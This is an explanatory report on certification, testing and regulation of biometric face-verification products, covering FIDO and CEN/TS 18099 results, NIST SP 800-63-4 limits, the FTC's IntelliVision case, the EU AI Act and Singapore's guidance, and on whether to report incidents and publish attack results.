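At the common level, the vendor must also declare a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 or better from its own data. The laboratory reviews the vendor's report and checks whether its own results are consistent with the declared rate. However, the FIDO Alliance (2024) treats these declarations as checklist items in its certification policy and does not expect laboratories to analyse them thoroughly.

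The FIDO Alliance's public list of certified products includes these five face checks.

| Vendor | Level | Strangers accepted | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 1 | 0.33% | 1.05% |
| Candour | 1 | 0.00% | 1.76% |
| iProov | 1 | 0.021% | 0.00% |
| Northern Point Technology | 1 | 0.00% | 1.11% and 0.36% for the two groups of attacks |
| Veriff | 2 | 0.001% | 0.90% |

Aware's rate of 0.33% matches one false accept in 300 pairs. A product with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce at least one false accept in a test of that size about 3% of the time, so the result is a reason to ask Aware for a larger test. Candour's rate of zero is hardly more informative, because 300 pairs without an error are still compatible with a true rate as high as 1% at 95% confidence.

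The attack success rates appear to be averages across kinds of artefact. Aware's 1.05% equals 22 successes in 2,100 attempts, and FIDO's rules would allow ten of those successes to come from one kind of artefact, a success rate of 6.7% for that kind. The laboratory has to report the rate for the most successful kind, but only the vendor may release the report, so buyers should ask the vendor for it.

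A certificate also covers only one version of the software. The FIDO Alliance (2024) issued iProov a certificate in July 2024 that expires in January 2028, after three years plus a six-month grace period. It names the product but not the version, which is 9.0.3 according to the public list. If the vendor makes a significant update or somebody finds a vulnerability, the vendor must send FIDO an analysis of the effects, and FIDO decides whether to require a new test. This is more practical than retesting every update, but it depends on the vendor to recognise which updates matter, and a small change to a neural network can have effects that only a new round of attacks would reveal.

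FIDO can suspend a certificate if it suspects a problem. FIDO then removes the product from its list of certified products but does not announce the suspension, so a bank that checked the list only before buying may never find out. Rechecking the list monthly would take almost no effort.

Test results also depend on the device and its settings. Veriff's entry on the list names two phones, the iPhone 16 and Galaxy S25. A letter from iBeta (2021) about an EyeVerify product names two iPhone models and the operating system version on each. Neither document is good evidence about a cheap phone with a poor camera. FIDO's laboratories must also keep the threshold at the vendor's chosen value throughout the test, so a bank that later changes it is no longer using the configuration that passed.

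### Certificates for injection attacks

The FIDO scheme gives little assurance against injection attacks, in which an attacker feeds false images into the software. *Face Verification*, a promotional page from the FIDO Alliance, lists these attacks among the threats that its certification tests. That is misleading, because under the current requirements the laboratory only checks the vendor's description of its protections. FIDO says it may add attempts to break in later.

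The European specification CEN/TS 18099 gives laboratories a method for testing injection attack detection. Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* reports that standards bodies plan to use it as the starting point for an international ISO/IEC standard. The laboratory Ingenium Biometrics completed a test of iProov's product under the specification in September 2025.

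Biometric Update describes the result as "Level 2 (High)", while iProov (2025) calls it "Level 4 (High)" under the European specification. SecurityBrief quotes a company statement that refers to "Ingenium Level 4", which suggests that the higher number comes from the laboratory's own scale. The test may have been demanding, but a buyer comparing two vendors could easily mistake a difference between scales for a difference in security. A buyer also cannot learn from the words "passed CEN/TS 18099" how many attacks the laboratory tried, of which kinds, or on which phones. A vendor should supply all three, along with the number of genuine users its product rejected.

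Injection tests become outdated especially quickly, because attackers can copy and improve software more easily than physical masks. A pass from 2025 is useful evidence that a vendor took the problem seriously, but weaker evidence that its product would stop the attacks used in 2027.

### The American federal limits

Governments can turn test results into requirements. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4), finalised in July 2025, apply to US federal agencies' online services, and other organisations can adopt them.

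*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) sets the rules for establishing who an applicant is. A companion volume with the same title (NIST, 2025) covers later logins.

| Measure | Establishing identity | Logging in |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (1:1) | At most 1 in 10,000 | At most 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group |
| False non-match rate | At most 1 in 100 | Should be under 5% |
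| Strangers matched in a 1:N search | At most 1 in 1,000 | No limit given |
| Impostor attacks accepted (IAPAR) | Must be under 7% | Should be under 7% |
| Fake documents accepted by software | At most 10% | Not applicable |

NIST used to allow up to 1 false match in 1,000. It tightened that limit to reflect improved technology and to align more closely with other standards, including FIDO's, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*.

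A FIDO certificate does not by itself show that a product meets NIST's new limit, because even FIDO's stricter laboratory test for face checks can establish only a rate below 1 in 3,000. iProov cites its certificate as evidence that it is aligned with the guidelines, but the certificate lists a false accept rate of 0.021%, or about 1 in 4,800, which is roughly twice NIST's limit. iProov may still meet the limit, because the FIDO figure covers whole transactions, which can include several attempts, while NIST's limit applies to single comparisons. An agency would need other evidence to be confident that it does.

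The limit for attacks is much looser than the one for chance matches. FaceTec, which sells liveness checks, urged NIST to set it at zero. According to FaceTec's comments on a draft, the draft limit for logins was 15%, and presentation attack detection (PAD) was only recommended. The final version lowers the limit to 7% and makes PAD compulsory for face recognition, though the 7% limit is still only a recommendation for logins. No test of practical size could prove a rate of zero, so FaceTec's proposal would in effect have required a perfect score on whatever attacks the laboratory chose. A limit of 1% on a larger test would be more informative than either 0% or 7% on a small one.

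The login rules allow a system with adequate presentation attack detection (PAD) ten consecutive failures before it must impose delays, and 100 before it must switch the biometric off. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a stranger relying on chance would have about a 1% chance of being accepted within 100 attempts. If attempts were independent, an artefact that worked 7% of the time would have about a 52% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and would almost certainly succeed within 100.

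NIST permits biometrics for login only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone, so a copied face is not enough. Services must always offer a non-biometric alternative and may not use voice comparison, though some banks do. NIST also recommends making the comparison on the user's own device, because central systems allow attacks on a larger scale.

Temoshok and colleagues set requirements for establishing identity, several of which would have helped in the cases at Clear and ABN AMRO. The service must notify the person at a validated postal address or phone number and explain how to dispute the enrolment. A validated email address is enough for the lowest level of assurance. This notice could alert an impersonated person to a false account within days. Staff who compare faces must be trained and pass a test every year, and the training should cover relatives,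 twins and other lookalikes.

The service must also check for signs that a picture did not come from a real camera or was altered. It must test its analysis software on forged and genuine media. But the guidelines set no maximum error rate for this software, so a service could comply with a detector that misses most forgeries, provided it documented the result.

The Kantara Initiative, a non-profit that certifies identity services, has turned NIST's new guidelines into assessment criteria, including some for injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. Biometric Update's *BixeLab joins FIDO Face Verification program, certifies Aware* describes BixeLab as one of only three laboratories in the world accredited to evaluate biometric systems under a NIST programme.

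### When a vendor has no evidence

The federal guidelines don't cover most private buyers of biometric products, but general consumer law still applies to what vendors tell them. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against IntelliVision, whose face recognition software was used in home security systems and smart home panels. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for its claim that the software could not be fooled by a photograph or video.

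The complaint also challenged claims that the software was among the most accurate on the market, had no racial or gender bias, and had learned from millions of faces. According to the FTC, the training pictures came from about 100,000 people, and IntelliVision had created variants of those pictures. The company settled, and the FTC made the order final in January 2025. The order imposes no fine, but it bars the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or ability to detect spoofing and requires the company to conduct competent testing before making such claims.

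No finite test can establish that a product "cannot be fooled by a photograph". A vendor could truthfully write that its product stopped all 150 photographs in a named laboratory's test, and the buyer would learn far more from that.

Deception law covers only false or unsupported claims, so a manufacturer can lawfully sell a phone whose face unlock opens to a photograph if it describes the feature honestly. Android's convenience class expressly allows for face unlock this weak. The FTC also acts after a product is on sale, and it can investigate only a small share of the market. The IntelliVision order would not compensate an owner whose door opened to a photograph.

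### Verification under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates biometric systems according to their purpose. Its strictest rules concern remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by searching a database, as when a camera scans a station for suspects. The Act bans most real-time use of these systems by police in public places and classifies other remote identification as high-risk.

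Biometric verification is exempt from this high-risk category if its sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, as in unlocking a phone or comparing a selfie with a passport. The Act's separate list of high-risk border systems also exempts the verification of travel documents.

The exemption rests on the view that verification affects fundamental rights much less than searching crowds does. That is right about surveillance, since a person who looks into a phone knows what is happening, but it has little bearing on false accepts. Li lost her savings in Beijing after face verification checks passed in her name.

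Some systems are not clearly either verification or remote identification. A door terminal that compares an employee's face with 5,000 stored faces performs a 1:N search, whereas the Act defines verification as a one-to-one comparison. But the system is probably not remote identification either, because the employee walks up and takes part. If the employer also used the terminal's camera to track people around the building, it would have a much weaker argument that the high-risk rules don't apply.

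The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical records, provide for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and security, including resistance to deliberate manipulation. They must also report serious incidents. These duties do not apply to a bank's ordinary face check, so the Act does not require a report when one produces a false accept.

Under data protection law, an organisation that uses a face or fingerprint to identify somebody needs a specific legal basis, such as explicit consent, and must protect the data. It often has to assess the risks before it starts. If a breach endangers people's rights, the organisation normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. An intruder who merely walks through a door may not have caused such a breach.

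The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties for stand-alone systems, including remote biometric identification, to 2 December 2027. The high-risk duties do not cover verification, so the delay makes little difference to it.

### Singapore's advice to banks

Financial regulators can go further because they supervise the institutions that rely on biometric checks. In a September 2025 information paper on deepfakes, the Monetary Authority of Singapore distinguishes attacks that defeat these checks from attacks that deceive staff or customers, and both from disinformation.

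The paper is guidance and sets no maximum rate for accepted attacks. A supervisor can still ask a bank what it did about the advice, so the paper carries more weight than a vendor's brochure. Guidance is also easier to adapt than a fixed rule as attacks change. But two banks can both say they use liveness detection when one accepts 1% of a certain kind of attack and the other accepts 50%. Asking each bank for rates measured at its own settings would show the difference.

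### Whether to report incidents and publish attack results

Regulators could require organisations to report false accepts and, separately, require laboratories to publish how often attacks succeeded. The arguments for each proposal are stronger for some kinds of information than for others.

Incident reporting is most useful where each organisation sees only a few cases. Suppose 40 banks use the same face check and each discovers three similar frauds in a year. Each bank could put its three cases down to bad luck, but the vendor and the regulator would see from all 120 that the product has a fault. Reports would also help a customer who disputes a payment, because the bank could no longer treat a match as near-proof if other banks had reported the same failure.

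Existing reporting rules mostly miss such patterns. Singapore's banks must tell the regulator within an hour of discovering a severe or widespread technology incident, but a single account opened by an impostor would not normally qualify. From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The Act expressly lists biometric readers among its important products, so it should cover door terminals like ZKTeco's. But manufacturers can report only the attacks they hear about, and usually the operator discovers an intruder.

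Mandatory reporting would make the organisations that investigate most carefully appear to have the worst systems. Reported numbers also depend on definitions, as India's official fraud counts showed after its reporting rules changed. A useful rule would require organisations to report the number of cases investigated as well as the number confirmed, and would keep its definitions stable. NIST already lists suspected and confirmed fraud rates among the measures for evaluating identity services, so federal agencies would have a starting point.

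Publishing attack results would be the most direct way to help buyers. Vendors now choose which results to reveal, and FIDO's laboratories are not allowed to release their reports. If every certificate gave the success rate of the most effective kind of attack, a bank could compare products without relying on vendors' announcements. Vendors of weak products would also have a commercial reason to improve them.

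The main objection to publishing these results is that criminals could read them too. If they learn that one product accepts half of a certain kind of attack, they know which banks to target. A bank cannot replace its supplier quickly, and owners of door terminals may take years to do so. Vendors might also stop volunteering for tests.

Keeping a product's failure rate secret protects users less when attackers can test the product privately. Anyone can buy a phone and test whether a photograph unlocks it, so hiding the rate mainly keeps the owner uninformed. A bank's remote check is harder to study because failed attempts may alert the bank, so secrecy is more useful there, at least until the bank has had time to fix the fault.

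NIST's guidelines are roughly right about which test results identity services must publish and which they must share only on request. Services must publish the results of their accuracy tests, though a summary is enough if they meet the limits. If the organisations that rely on them ask, they must also provide the results of their tests on forged media, including which kinds of forgery they tried and how many they missed. Those organisations can then choose and configure a product sensibly without the details being made public. It would be better if services had to supply these results before a contract was signed, since a buyer who does not know they exist will not ask for them.

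Incidents could first be reported to the regulator in confidence and published later. The regulator could warn other users of the product at once and give the manufacturer a deadline for a fix. It could then publish the product's name and version, the broad category of attack and the number of cases, but not the method. The deadline is essential because a manufacturer could otherwise keep the fault secret indefinitely by never responding. If no fix were possible, owners would need the warning even more, so they could add a second check or replace the device.
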